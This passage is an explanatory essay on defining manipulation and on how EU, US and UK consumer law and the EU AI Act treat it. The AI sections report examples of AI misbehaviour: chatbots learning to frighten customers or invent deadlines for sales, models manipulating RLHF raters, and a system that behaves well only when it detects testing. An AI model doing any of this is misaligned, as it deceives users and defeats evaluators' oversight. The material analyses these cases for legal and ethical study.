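Several of these accounts refer to bad reasons or unsuitable emotions, so they need a standard for what is bad or unsuitable. Suppose Ana's brother believes in astrology and sincerely warns her that Saturday is a terrible day to sign anything. Mills, and Noggle in his 1996 paper, judge a reason by the influencer's own standard. On their view, the brother isn't manipulating Ana, because he thinks his reason is a good one. Hanna applies an objective standard, by which the reason is bad whatever the brother thinks.

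The two standards can also conflict in the other direction. If he invents a crash and the car happens to have been in one, he has given Ana a false belief by his own standard but a true one by the objective standard.

The influencer's standard matches the way we think about lying. As Klenk notes, it also avoids the difficult task of working out which norms for beliefs, desires and emotions are objectively correct. But it too easily excuses people whose standards are warped. A brother who thinks Ana owes him lifelong obedience will consider her guilt entirely appropriate, so by his own standard he isn't tricking her. This is a serious problem for guilt trips in particular, because people who use them often feel that others owe them.

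An objective standard carries a different risk, that outsiders may treat choices they dislike as evidence of manipulation. The Stanford entry describes Sarah Skwire's criticism of *Phishing for Phools*, in which the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller call various sales practices manipulative. Skwire objected that they did so because they thought the customers' choices were irrational, and that this showed contempt for people poorer than themselves. An objective standard for reasons doesn't have to lead to this mistake, but anyone who applies it should be able to identify something wrong with the sales practice itself.

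Barnhill thinks ordinary usage is inconsistent about which standard applies. It may be best to use the two standards for different questions. The influencer's standard helps us decide whether the brother acted manipulatively, and the objective standard helps us decide whether Ana ended up with a bad reason. The astrologer gave her a bad reason in good faith, so she can complain about his advice without accusing him of manipulation.

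### Can we manage without a definition?

Some philosophers doubt that any definition will work. The Stanford entry quotes Felicia Ackerman, who argued in 1995 that the word "manipulation" is linked to many features, including deceptiveness, pressure, shrewdness and playing on non-rational impulses. No feature on her list is necessary or sufficient for manipulation.

Cohen developed this idea in detail in a 2025 book. He thinks manipulation is a cluster concept, meaning we recognise cases by how closely they resemble the clearest examples. He sees a metaphor behind the concept, of operating a person like a machine. An influence fits the metaphor better when it has more of certain features, such as getting inside someone's head, exploiting psychological weaknesses, lacking transparency, having effects the person doesn't want, and departing from what we would expect in the situation. Many of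 these features come in degrees, so there is no sharp boundary between manipulation and other influence.

On this view, the guilt trip is a fairly central case of manipulation, because the brother exploits Ana's feelings to get a result she doesn't want. His sincere worry is much less central. But if he exaggerated it little by little, no single step would turn it into manipulation.

Cohen also counts many harmless things as manipulation, such as soothing someone's insecurities to make a conversation go more smoothly. He concludes that manipulation is "not even typically bad". His definition, like the neutral ones in section 1, leaves open which cases deserve criticism.

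Others think we can make progress without settling the matter. Barnhill argued in 2022 that, for many practical purposes, it is better to identify the particular feature that led someone to complain of manipulation and ask whether that feature is a problem. In the nagging case, the feature might be that the brother kept calling after Ana asked him to stop. We can criticise that whether or not it meets a definition of manipulation.

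Gibert (2023), in *The Wrong of Wrongful Manipulation*, notes that most philosophers try to describe what makes manipulation wrong in non-moral terms. According to the Stanford entry, she thinks wrongful manipulation is wrong only because it violates some other right, so we can answer important moral questions about manipulation without defining it. Her view fits the invented crash if people have a right not to be lied to. It is harder to name the right that a guilt trip violates. A "right not to be guilt-tripped" would explain nothing, so Gibert needs a right that we have independent reason to accept.

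In *Defining Manipulation*, Sunstein (2025) agrees that there is no single definition but offers a working one. He describes manipulation as influence that doesn't respect a person's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. According to the Stanford entry, he also proposes a legal right against certain forms of manipulation and thinks an approximate definition is enough for that purpose.

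The sceptics are probably right that any definition will leave borderline cases. That matters less if people mainly need to identify clear abuses. But even someone who only lists suspicious features has to explain why each is on the list, and the accounts above supply most of those explanations.

### Manipulation by machines

Accounts based on what manipulators believe or care about have the same problem with software that Section 1 described for intention. The Stanford entry gives the hypothetical example of an algorithm that tries out different versions of an online platform and keeps whichever gets people to buy more. It could end up with a design that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen it. Some philosophers would say that the algorithm manipulates people only in a looser sense. Others would blame designers who didn't take enough care to prevent it.

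In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll and colleagues suggest looking at four features instead of human intention: incentives, intent as shown by behaviour, covertness and harm. The sales chatbot from section 4, which could earn rewards by frightening customers, can illustrate these features.

The chatbot's incentive to frighten customers isn't enough for manipulation, because the chatbot may never have learned to act on it. An incentive isn't necessary either, because language models learn from text written by people, including some manipulative text, and can imitate that text without any reward for manipulating anyone.

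For Carroll and colleagues, a system intends an effect if we can understand it as planning how its behaviour will serve some objective, which doesn't require consciousness. Researchers have proposed several ways to check for intent. Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner propose checking, roughly, whether the system had alternatives and whether the action was at least as good as any of them, given the system's own goals and model of the world. Another way is to check whether the system would adapt if its actions had different effects. If the chatbot stopped frightening people when fear stopped producing sales, that would be evidence that it had been using fear to sell.

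The first method is hard to apply because researchers often can't see a language model's goals or its model of the world. Ignoring intent is also a problem, because a system that frightened one customer while trying out random actions would count as manipulative, although it has no tendency to frighten customers.

Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think it is probably necessary for manipulation. In their view, people who know about an influence are being persuaded if they agree to it and coerced if they don't, which makes nagging a form of coercion. But their paper also describes coercion as leaving someone only one acceptable option, and Ana could ignore the calls and buy the car, so nagging doesn't fit either category well.

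Harm separates the cases that most need attention from those that might do good, such as a default that increases organ donation. Carroll and colleagues discuss one definition that says an action harms people if they would have been better off without it. This definition also requires a comparison with what would otherwise have happened, but of people's welfare instead of their decisions, so it has the same problem of choosing a baseline. Carroll and colleagues add that judgments about which changes in people's beliefs or preferences are harmful will often be politically contentious.

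They don't combine the four features into a final definition, but they make clear that manipulation doesn't require falsehood. Someone who wants to stop you from boarding a plane can tell you about real recent crashes. The reports are true, but they make your flight seem much more dangerous than it is. The brother's warning about the gearbox is different because the danger he warns about is real.

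### How the decision came about

Almost all these accounts look at how an influence works or at the influencer's attitude. None of them treats a changed decision as enough.

Klenk (2022), in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, argues that people's behaviour alone can't show whether they were manipulated. Manipulation can lead people to fall in love, buy a television or believe that an election was rigged, but so can other causes, and the result may look exactly the same. He imagines a version of *Othello* in which Desdemona really has been unfaithful. Othello's belief is then true, but he can still complain about how Iago led him to it. If a bad dream had instead led him to believe it falsely, he would be badly mistaken, but nobody would have manipulated him.

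Klenk concludes that a belief or action is manipulated because of its history, and specifically that an injustice, such as lying to Othello, must help explain it. The same approach works for Ana. All six calls save her from a car with a failing gearbox, so she can't tell from her decision or its quality whether she has a complaint. She has to ask what her brother did to bring about her decision and, if Gorin or Klenk is right, why he chose to do it that way.

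## What role does a changed decision play in consumer protection law?

Consumer law doesn't apply to Ana's brother, because he isn't a trader, but it would apply to a car dealer who used the same tactics to sell her something. Judges and regulators often ask whether a buyer would have decided differently without a sales practice, mostly to find out whether the practice mattered. Whether it was improper is a separate question, and a seller usually breaks the law only if the practice was improper and also mattered.

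### Professional diligence and material distortion

The European Union's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005) covers almost everything traders do to promote, sell or supply products to consumers. Under its general clause, Article 5(2), a practice is unfair if it meets two conditions:

1. It is contrary to professional diligence, the skill and care that consumers can reasonably expect of a trader who follows honest market practice and acts in good faith.
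2. It materially distorts the economic behaviour of the average consumer, or is likely to.

To count as material distortion, a practice must "appreciably impair the consumer's ability to make an informed decision", and this must cause the consumer to take a transactional decision that they would not otherwise have taken. The European Union's (2026) consolidated text of 27 September still contains this definition, and the EU's AI Act reuses much of its wording. Transactional decisions include decisions about whether and on what terms to buy, pay for or keep a product, and whether to exercise a contractual right, even if the consumer decides to do nothing.

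A changed decision, D(m) ≠ D(0), is therefore only half of the second condition. The Directive's introduction also comes close to rejecting the changed-decision test. It accepts product placement, branding and incentives that influence what people buy, as long as they don't impair anyone's ability to make an informed decision. For example, a dealer who includes a set of winter tyres may sell Ana a car she would not otherwise have bought. The offer changes her decision, but she can still make an informed one because she knows exactly what she is getting.

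In *Judgment in Case C-310/15* (2016), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) applied the general clause to a more common kind of package. Vincent Deroo-Blanquart had bought a Sony laptop in France with Windows preinstalled and refused to accept the operating system's terms. Selling computers this way surely affects which software people use, but the Court held that it is not in itself unfair. It left the national court to check, among other things, whether the seller had informed buyers properly.

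Because of the words "is likely to", an authority doesn't have to find a customer whose decision changed or work out what that customer would have done otherwise. Article 11 lets courts and authorities stop a practice without proof of loss, intention or negligence. They can also prohibit a practice that is about to start, before any customer has made a decision.

Asking about likely effects also solves some of the puzzles from section 3. A dealer's lie can be unlawful even if Ana checks the records and isn't fooled, because it was likely to fool an average buyer. If two dealers send her forged reports at the same moment, both can be liable, because each report is the kind that is likely to change a buyer's decision.

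### Misleading acts and omissions

Most cases don't reach the general clause, because the Directive has more specific rules on misleading and aggressive practices. Under Article 6, a practice misleads if it contains false information, or deceives people in some other way "even if the information is factually correct". The deception must concern a listed matter, such as the product's price, risks or availability, or the trader's motives. The practice must also be likely to change a transactional decision.

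In the CJEU's *Trento Sviluppo v AGCM* (2013), case C-281/12, an Italian supermarket had advertised a cheap laptop but had none when a customer came to buy it. The Court held that to be a misleading act, a practice must be false or deceptive and must also be likely to change a decision. A false statement that makes no difference to buyers is therefore not a misleading act. If a dealer's website calls a car's paint "midnight blue" when the manufacturer calls it "deep blue", the mistake probably doesn't affect anyone's decision to buy.

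Crowell's *Unfair EU Commercial Practices over the Past Year* explains that in *Trento Sviluppo*, the Court counted the decision to travel to the shop or enter it, even though the customer couldn't have bought the laptop advertised in the leaflet. This makes the condition about decisions easy to meet, since almost any effective advert will bring somebody into the shop. Whether an advert is lawful therefore depends on whether it is found to be false or deceptive.

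*Canal Digital* (C-611/14) concerned information that was true but misleading. According to Gough Square, a set of barristers' chambers, the company advertised television subscriptions in Denmark by prominently displaying a low monthly price. It showed a further charge, due every six months, less prominently or left it out. If the monthly price were €20 and the six-monthly charge €60, for example, the subscription would cost €30 a month, 50% more than the advertised monthly price.

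The Court held that a trader's offer can include all the information the Directive requires and still mislead people, as the extract in IPPT's *Dividing subscription fees into monthly and six-monthly components* shows. According to *EU Court of Justice forbids dividing price into components*, a summary by the Finnish consumer authority (KKV), splitting a price is misleading if the emphasis on one part gives consumers a mistaken impression and leads them to a different decision. The Court thus considered what people would come to believe as well as whether each sentence was true. An AI system could mislead people in the same way by leaving every drawback of a product to the last line of its answer.

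A practice can be misleading even if it reaches only one person. In a 2015 case, the cable company UPC had given wrong information to a single customer, and the Court treated this as a misleading practice. According to IPPT's *Unfair commercial practices*, the Court held that nobody needed to show a separate breach of professional diligence, because misleading people is already improper.

Section 2 raised the problem of choosing a baseline for silence. Article 7 of the Directive, which covers omissions, sets one by specifying what a trader has to tell people. Leaving out material information is misleading if the average consumer needs it for an informed decision and its absence is therefore likely to change that decision. When an advert gives enough detail for someone to buy, the required information includes the product's main characteristics and the full price. Hiding this information in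 unclear wording also counts as an omission, as does hiding that a message is meant to sell something.

A court therefore compares the trader's message with one that included these facts, not with everything a fully informed consumer would know.

### Pressure

Under Articles 8 and 9, a practice is aggressive if it uses harassment, coercion or undue influence, significantly impairs people's freedom of choice, and is likely to change a transactional decision. Undue influence means exploiting a position of power to pressure consumers in a way that significantly limits their ability to make an informed decision. Courts consider factors such as the timing and persistence of the practice and whether the trader knowingly exploited a misfortune serious enough to impair someone's judgment. They also consider obstacles to leaving a contract, including the "roach motel" designs from section 4.

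In *Orange Polska* (C-628/17), decided in 2019, a Polish telephone company sent couriers to customers who had ordered a contract online or by phone. The customer had to decide whether to sign while the courier waited. The Polish consumer authority thought this put people under unfair pressure. The CJEU ruled that the arrangement was not always aggressive, because customers could have read the terms beforehand. It would become aggressive if the courier's behaviour made customers uncomfortable or confused their thinking about the decision.

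In the Court's examples, a courier warns a customer that she will get worse terms if she doesn't sign now, or tells her that his employer will give him a bad evaluation if she delays. The second remark is close to a guilt trip, and even if it is true, it doesn't help her judge the contract. The first is close to the case in section 5 of a seller who truthfully tells Ana that the price will go up on Monday. Such a warning is useful information if the customer hears it by phone a week before, but it could contribute to undue influence if it comes from a courier standing in her hallway, waiting for her to sign. So a court has to know how and where the trader applied the pressure, and it would learn very little from the number of signatures.

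### The blacklist

Annex I of the Directive is a blacklist of practices that are unfair in all circumstances. The 2005 version had 31 entries. For these, an authority doesn't need to show that the practice changed a decision or was likely to. Four of them correspond closely to tactics from earlier sections:

- falsely stating that an offer will last only a very short time, to get people to decide at once (number 7)
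- making a materially inaccurate claim about the risk to the safety of consumers or their families if they don't buy (number 12)
- contacting people persistently by phone, email or similar means when they don't want it (number 26)
- telling consumers explicitly that the trader's job or livelihood is at risk if they don't buy (number 30).

The last entry applies even if the trader is telling the truth, because lawmakers prohibited the statement for the kind of pressure it creates. A salesman may really lose his job if Ana doesn't buy the car, but that is no reason to think the car is a good one.

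A changed decision isn't necessary for a practice to be unfair. A company that proved every customer had recognized its fake deadline as fake would still have broken the law, because fake deadlines are on the blacklist. A defender of the changed-decision test could answer that lawmakers blacklisted these practices because they distort choices so often that proving it in every case would waste time. This is probably part of the explanation, but even if lawmakers presumed that these practices change decisions, traders can't rebut that presumption.

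### A safety warning and a countdown timer

Suppose an online shop sells carbon monoxide alarms, and 20 of every 100 visitors with a gas boiler buy one. The shop tests two changes to the page. One is a notice explaining that a faulty boiler can give off carbon monoxide, a gas that people can't see or smell and that can kill them. The other is a timer showing that the current price will end in ten minutes. The timer is false, because it restarts whenever it reaches zero and the price never changes. Each change on its own raises sales from 20 to 30 in every 100.

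The notice is lawful because it is true, concerns the danger the alarm is for, and helps visitors make an informed decision. Ten more people in every 100 decided differently, but the shop did not impair their ability to decide. The timer is unlawful under number 7 on the blacklist. The shop can't defend it by pointing out that alarms save lives or that the extra buyers were glad to have one.

Small changes to the two messages can reverse these results, sometimes without affecting sales at all:

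| What the shop shows | Buyers per 100 | Lawful under the Directive? |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate notice about carbon monoxide | 30 | Yes |
| A notice that grossly exaggerates the danger | 30 | No, number 12 |
| A false countdown timer | 30 | No, number 7 |
| A false countdown timer that every visitor ignores | 20 | No, number 7 |
| A timer for an offer that really does end | 30 | Yes, unless something else about it misleads or pressures people |

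An accurate notice could still be part of an aggressive practice. If the shop learned from local news that a family had died of carbon monoxide poisoning and phoned their relatives that evening to sell them alarms, it might be knowingly exploiting a misfortune. An authority would also have to show that the calls were likely to change the relatives' decisions, because this practice is not on the blacklist.

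### American and British law

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on "unfair or deceptive" practices and tests for unfairness and deception separately. Under its 1983 Policy Statement on Deception, a practice is deceptive if it is material and likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances. A claim is material if it is likely to affect what people choose or do about a product. The FTC reasons that a material deception probably harms consumers because they would probably have chosen differently without it. It presumes that express claims are material, so it would rarely need sales figures to act against a false countdown timer.

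A 1965 Supreme Court case, *FTC v. Colgate-Palmolive*, shows how much this differs from asking whether buyers got what they wanted. A television advert seemed to show a razor shaving sandpaper moments after someone had applied the company's shaving cream, but the razor was actually scraping sand off plexiglass. The Court held that the advert was deceptive even if the cream really did make it possible to shave sandpaper, because viewers believed they had seen the proof themselves. The company had given people a false reason to believe something that might be true, much as Ana's brother invented a crash for a car that really did have a bad gearbox.

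A practice is unfair under American law if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid, and benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh the injury. This test, which Congress wrote into law in 1994, doesn't mention decisions, although the FTC has often applied it to sellers who obstruct people's choices. In the 1980s the pest control company Orkin raised the yearly fees of customers whose contracts promised the fees would never rise. The FTC found this unfair, and a federal appeals court agreed. The customers lost money because Orkin broke its promise, whether or not they had decided anything differently.

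The American unfairness test covers guilt trips and nagging less well than the EU's rules on aggressive practices do. Under the FTC's 1980 statement on unfairness, emotional distress alone does not ordinarily make a practice unfair. A seller who made Ana miserable until she bought a fairly priced car might therefore not violate the test, unless the FTC could show a substantial injury other than her distress.

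Britain based its 2008 rules on the Directive, when it was still an EU member. In April 2025 it replaced them with part of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, which keeps the same basic design. A practice is unfair if it involves a misleading act or omission, aggression or a lack of professional diligence, and is likely to cause the average consumer to take a different transactional decision. The Act also has a blacklist, which includes false time limits.

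Under the Directive, leaving out required information is unfair only if the omission is likely to change a consumer's decision. The Act drops this condition when a trader invites people to buy something and leaves out required information, such as the total price with unavoidable fees. This makes the rule easier to enforce, but a trader can also break it through an omission that nobody would have cared about, so regulators have to choose their cases sensibly. The Competition and Markets Authority can now fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover without going to court first.

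### The average consumer and personalised influence

Under the Directive, judges ask whether a practice is likely to change the decision of the average consumer, who is "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". When traders aim a practice at a particular group, such as children, judges consider an average member of that group. They do the same when the trader could have foreseen that the practice was likely to affect only a clearly identifiable group that is vulnerable because of age, infirmity or credulity.

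The Directive states that the average-consumer benchmark is "not a statistical test". If a trial found that a banner changed the purchases of 5% of visitors, the judge would have no rule for deciding whether 5% is enough. The benchmark exists partly to be fair to traders. Without it, a café that advertised the best coffee in the world could be liable if even one customer took the claim literally.

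*Compass Banca* (C-646/22), decided in November 2024, raised the question of how rational this average consumer is. An Italian bank had offered people personal loans together with unrelated insurance, and they signed both contracts at the same time. A customer could easily suppose that the loan depended on the insurance. The Italian consumer authority considered the practice aggressive, and the court that heard the appeal asked the CJEU whether the average consumer can have cognitive biases, meaning predictable errors of judgment.

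According to IPPT's *CJEU* (2025), a summary of the ruling, the Court accepted that biases can affect even a reasonably well-informed consumer, but held that not every risk of bias amounts to material distortion. Lewis Silkin (2024), a law firm, reports that the joint offer was not aggressive in itself because it did not involve harassment, coercion or undue influence. The way the bank framed the offer could still be misleading. The Court also allowed authorities that have found such a practice unfair to order a pause for reflection between the two signatures, if no less restrictive measure would work as well.

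The limit is sensible because every list of products has something at the top, and people may be more likely to choose it for that reason alone. If a bias and a changed decision were enough to break the law, no shop could lawfully arrange its shelves. An authority has to identify how the trader used the bias, for instance by making optional insurance look compulsory.

Critics think the Court should have gone further. In *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca*, Hinrichs and De Hert call the ruling a cautious update and report growing criticism that the model of a rational, informed consumer does not account for imbalances of power that companies build into digital services. In *The bounded rationality of the average consumer*, Poznański approves of the ruling for letting courts consider the limits of human decision-making, but criticizes it in other respects.

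Personalised influence makes the criticism much stronger. Take the shopping app from section 5, which learns when a customer feels lonely and sends her offers then. Suppose it does something similar for a thousand customers, and finds that one spends most after an argument and another when he can't sleep. Each of these offers would have little effect on an average consumer at an average hour. A judge who assessed the offers by that consumer's likely reaction would find no distortion, even though the app sent each one when the customer was least able to resist. The rule on vulnerable groups may not help either, because the thousand customers have little in common except that the app has found a weakness in each of them.

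A defender of the benchmark can reply that the relevant practice is the targeting, not the individual offer the judge examined. An average consumer probably would spend more if a company always approached her at her weakest moment. The rules also protect individuals to some extent. The UPC case involved one customer, and the rule against exploiting a serious misfortune concerns the judgment of the person who suffers it. Assessing each real consumer instead of the average one would create a new problem, because authorities would have to establish what every customer would have done without the message.

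The reply works in principle, but an authority has to find out how the targeting is done, which is difficult when each customer sees something different and only the company has the records. The rule on misfortunes also covers only those "of which the trader is aware", which leaves a gap because software can learn that a customer buys more at eleven at night without anyone at the company knowing that she is lonely.

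### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a regulation that would replace the Directive. It keeps the general clause, the rules on misleading and aggressive practices and the blacklist, so the changed decision would keep its present role in them. The proposal is now before the European Parliament and the Council and is not yet law. Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Digitalregeln*, a collection of experts' comments, cite a timetable under which all of it would apply by 2030 at the latest.

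Some of the changes respond to the criticism of the average consumer. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the new rule on vulnerability would cover any misfortune or circumstance serious enough to impair a consumer's judgment, as well as disability, age and credulity. A recently bereaved customer could then count as vulnerable. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome this change in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* and point out that continuing to use a service would expressly count as a transactional decision. A design that keeps people scrolling for another hour could then count as distorting their economic behaviour even if they buy nothing.

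Article 10 would prohibit online interfaces that are likely to "deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise materially distort their behaviour. A new part of the blacklist would name particular designs, and the Commission could add to it without a new law. EUbusiness' *New EU rules on consumer fairness to protect consumers online* (2026) gives the example of fake claims that a product has almost sold out. Sibony and colleagues want the Commission to have the same power over the whole blacklist, since traders also invent new tricks in shops and on doorsteps.

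Breaking any of the new digital rules would be unfair in itself, with no need to show a likely effect on decisions. Busch explains that one rule would let a free trial turn into a paid subscription only if the customer expressly agreed when the trial ended. Today a company can profit from people who forget to cancel, and an authority that objects may have to argue about what those customers would have done with a clearer reminder. Under the new rule, the authority would only need to check whether they had agreed. Busch notes that the rule wouldn't cover trials that cost a token amount, such as one euro, which looks like an easy way to avoid it.

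The proposal does less about personalised influence. Article 13 would prohibit personalised prices that are reasonably likely to cause harm, but only if the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the customer is a minor or vulnerable, and traders wouldn't have to collect extra data to find out. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog also notes that the Commission's impact assessment had favoured a general ban on personalised adverts that exploit consumers' vulnerabilities. The proposed article on advertising instead covers only adverts aimed at minors and adverts based on especially sensitive data, such as health data. If the shopping app worked out from a customer's purchases alone that eleven at night was the best time to reach her, an authority would probably have to rely on Article 10 or the general clause, and show that the app's timing was likely to manipulate her or distort what she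 bought.

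## How does the EU AI Act separate manipulation from lawful persuasion?

The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, takes the idea of material distortion from the consumer directive in section 6 and applies it beyond shopping. Article 5(1)(a) bans certain manipulative and deceptive AI systems, and has applied since 2 February 2025. A company that breaks it risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

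The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how it interprets the ban. They aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Because the fines are so high, the Commission thinks authorities should interpret the ban narrowly.

### Four conditions

The Commission divides Article 5(1)(a) into four conditions:

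1. Someone places an AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have the aim or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. This means that they appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and so lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
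4. The distorted behaviour causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

All four conditions must hold at once, and the technique must plausibly cause the distorted behaviour, which must in turn plausibly cause the harm. The Future of Privacy Forum counts this causal link as a fifth condition. The changed decision, D(m) ≠ D(0), is only part of the third condition, as it is in the Directive, but the Directive does not require significant harm.

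Suppose Ana has €20,000 in a savings account and would leave it there if nobody advised her. She asks her bank's chatbot about it. The table applies the Commission's reading to four things the bank might have designed the chatbot to do.

| What happens | Banned technique? | Ana's decision changed? | Significant harm to Ana? | Does the Act ban it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot describes a share fund accurately, including the risk of heavy losses. Ana invests and loses half her money. | No | Yes | Yes | No |
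| It falsely says the fund can't lose money. Ana believes it, invests and loses half her money. | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| It falsely says the price of a €5 guide to investing will double in ten minutes. Ana buys the guide. | Yes | Yes | No | No, but consumer law does |
| It falsely says the fund can't lose money. Ana doesn't believe it and leaves her savings alone. | Yes | No | No | Probably, if other customers are likely to believe it and lose money |

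In the first case, the bank has not broken the ban despite the serious harm, because the chatbot told Ana what she needed to know. The changed-decision test would still count the case as manipulation.

The wording of the Act leaves some doubt about the last case. In the Directive, "likely to" applies to the distortion, whereas in Article 5(1)(a), "reasonably likely" applies only to the harm, and the clause refers to "causing" people to take a different decision. The European Commission interprets the two laws consistently, so in its view an authority needs only sufficient indication that the technique is likely to distort behaviour. This is sensible for a law meant to prevent harm, but the Court could read the clause more strictly.

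### Which techniques count?

The Act doesn't define any of the three kinds of technique, so the European Commission supplies definitions. A technique is subliminal if people remain unaware of the influence, how it works, or its effects on their decisions or opinions. Examples include images shown too briefly to notice and sounds too quiet to hear. The Commission also includes misdirection, which draws people's attention to one thing so that they miss another.

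Purposefully manipulative techniques aim to influence people in ways that undermine their autonomy and free choice, typically by exploiting their biases, psychological weaknesses or situation. One example is background sound that makes users anxious. Recital 29, an introductory passage of the Act, extends the ban to influences that people notice but can't control or resist. A chatbot that wore users down with guilt trips could meet this condition, although it would not be manipulative under the hidden-influence account in section 5.

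Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information with the aim or effect of deceiving people and undermining their free choice. For example, a chatbot might imitate the voice of someone's relative to ask for money.

Although the ban uses the word "purposefully", the Commission says it can cover a system that manipulates people without anyone having intended it to. Citing Carroll and colleagues' paper on manipulation by AI systems, the Commission notes that a system can learn manipulative techniques from its training data. A system can also learn them through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of its answers serve as rewards, because manipulating the raters can earn higher ratings. This interpretation avoids the problem from section 1, where a definition based on human intention implied that a harmful system had manipulated no one.

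The Commission exempts manipulation that is "merely incidental" if the company has taken suitable precautions against any significant harm that is reasonably likely. It treats hallucinations, which are unintended false statements from language models, similarly. A company is more likely to fall outside the ban if it has warned users, built in safeguards and kept the system out of sensitive areas such as health and elections.

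An incidental falsehood is not always easy to tell from a learned technique. A deadline that a sales chatbot invents at random, once in 10,000 conversations, looks like an error. If the chatbot invents deadlines mainly when customers hesitate, it has probably learned to do so because deadlines produce sales. An authority would need to examine many conversations to see the difference. The company's precautions are relevant to whether it deserves a fine, but they don't change the effect on a customer who believed a false deadline.

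In one of the Commission's examples of deception, a system learns to recognise when people are testing it, behaves well during the test, and then goes back to its old behaviour. The distorted decision would presumably be the testers' approval of the system, and the harm could fall on later users. The clause allows for this because it includes harm to "another person".

### When is a decision distorted?

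The European Commission takes material distortion to mean a substantial effect on someone's behaviour that undermines their free choice, so a minor influence is not enough. To make an informed decision, people must understand their options, the risks and benefits of each, and how the AI system might affect their own behaviour. An authority can check whether they understood these things. In the second case in the table, Ana didn't understand the fund's main risk because the chatbot had lied about it.

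The definitions are less helpful when nobody has said anything false. The Commission describes a manipulative technique as one that undermines free choice, and says a decision is materially distorted when coercion, deception or manipulation takes the influence beyond lawful persuasion. Each definition therefore relies on the other. If a companion app tells a user that it will be lonely without him, an authority can't decide from these definitions alone whether the app is manipulating him or distorting his decision. The authority would need more specific evidence, such as records showing that the app used the line only when he tried to cancel.

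The Commission addresses one weakness of consumer law. An authority would normally consider how a technique affects an average member of the group it targets, but it may consider a specific individual when the manipulation is highly personalised. A separate ban, in Article 5(1)(b), covers exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The Commission says that loneliness is not on that list, but that exploiting it may fall under Article 5(1)(a). That could apply to the shopping app from section 5, which sends a customer offers when she is lonely, but only if the app causes significant harm or is likely to. One unwanted pair of shoes would not be enough, but months of late-night purchases that left her in debt might be.

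### Reason, emotion and openness

According to the European Commission, lawful persuasion may appeal "to reason and emotions", but it also involves explaining the AI system's objectives and how it works, providing relevant and accurate information, and helping people evaluate that information and choose freely. Manipulation usually relies on hidden techniques and leads people to decisions they might not have made if they had been fully aware of the influence. The Commission uses this awareness test, discussed in section 4, to describe most manipulation but not to define it.

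The Commission is right to allow emotional appeals, because an honest warning can be frightening (see section 2). But it doesn't explain how strong an appeal may be, or whether a system may express feelings it doesn't have.

Few persuaders meet the whole description. In the British experiment in section 4, a chatbot argued for a policy with facts and evidence, but it was instructed to hide that it was trying to persuade. Because it hid its aim, it wasn't using persuasion in the Commission's sense. The Act probably wouldn't ban it either, since a short conversation about a policy is unlikely to cause anyone significant harm. Influence can therefore fail to meet the Commission's standard for persuasion without being banned.

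### Subliminal lessons and subliminal therapy

The European Commission's examples show that consent and harm both matter. In one, an AI system uses subliminal techniques to help people learn a foreign language faster. The Commission says this isn't manipulative if the system is open about what it does and users freely agree to it.

This seems right. The learners can't notice each hidden word, but they know the method and have chosen to use it to learn vocabulary. Their consent is limited to that purpose, so it wouldn't cover hidden messages in the app urging them to renew their subscriptions.

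In the second example, a therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to steer users towards healthier habits, including giving up smoking. Quitting may cause them discomfort and stress, but the Commission considers this temporary, unavoidable and outweighed by the benefits to their health. The chatbot is therefore unlikely to cause significant harm, so the ban doesn't apply.

The Commission doesn't specify whether these users agreed to the subliminal techniques. If they did, the language example suggests that nobody manipulated them. If they didn't, the chatbot resembles the benevolent manipulator in section 4, who lied to people so that they would end up with good cars. A smoker who discovered that a chatbot had secretly influenced him could reasonably object, even if he was glad to have quit. The Commission places the example under a heading about manipulative, deceptive and exploitative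 systems that are unlikely to cause significant harm, so a system that falls outside the ban may still fail to respect its users.

Some companies send their own staff AI-written phishing emails as training. An employee who clicks on the link was deliberately deceived into that decision. The Commission leaves this outside the AI Act's ban on manipulation because the deception is temporary, teaches people to spot real attacks and causes no significant harm.

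Other laws can still apply to systems that the ban doesn't cover. EU broadcasting rules, for example, prohibit subliminal techniques in commercials whether or not they harm anyone.

### Does persuasion have to benefit both sides?

The European Commission also distinguishes manipulation from persuasion by who benefits. Manipulation often benefits the manipulator at the other person's expense, while persuasion aims to inform and convince, "aligning interests and benefits for both parties".

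If persuaders had to share their listeners' interests, many honest sellers would fail the requirement. Ana wants to pay as little as possible for a car, and the dealer hopes she will pay €500 more than he would have accepted, but he can still describe the car accurately and answer all her questions. A charity's chatbot that honestly explains what a donation will do is still persuading, even though giving leaves the donor poorer. Shared interests don't guarantee honesty either, since the benevolent manipulator wanted exactly what her listeners wanted.

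An authority should treat a conflict of interests as a reason to look more closely. A seller who profits from a customer's mistake has a motive to cause one, so the authority should check what the seller said and hid. In the Commission's example, a system secretly reads shoppers' emotions and offers them higher prices when they are most likely to buy. This is manipulative because the system secretly exploits their moods. An ordinary shop also gains when customers pay more, but people don't call a clearly marked price manipulation. Article 5(1)(a) doesn't mention the influencer's interests.

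Tegan Cohen (2023), in *Regulating Manipulative Artificial Intelligence*, reports a related idea from Naomi Jacobs, that persuasive technology serves the personal goals of the people it influences and that they know it is trying to influence them. An app that uses peer pressure to help someone stop smoking could meet this standard. The standard suits apps that people choose in order to change themselves, but it is too narrow for persuasion in general. It would exclude an honest warning to a man who wants to drive home drunk, because the warning opposes his goal.

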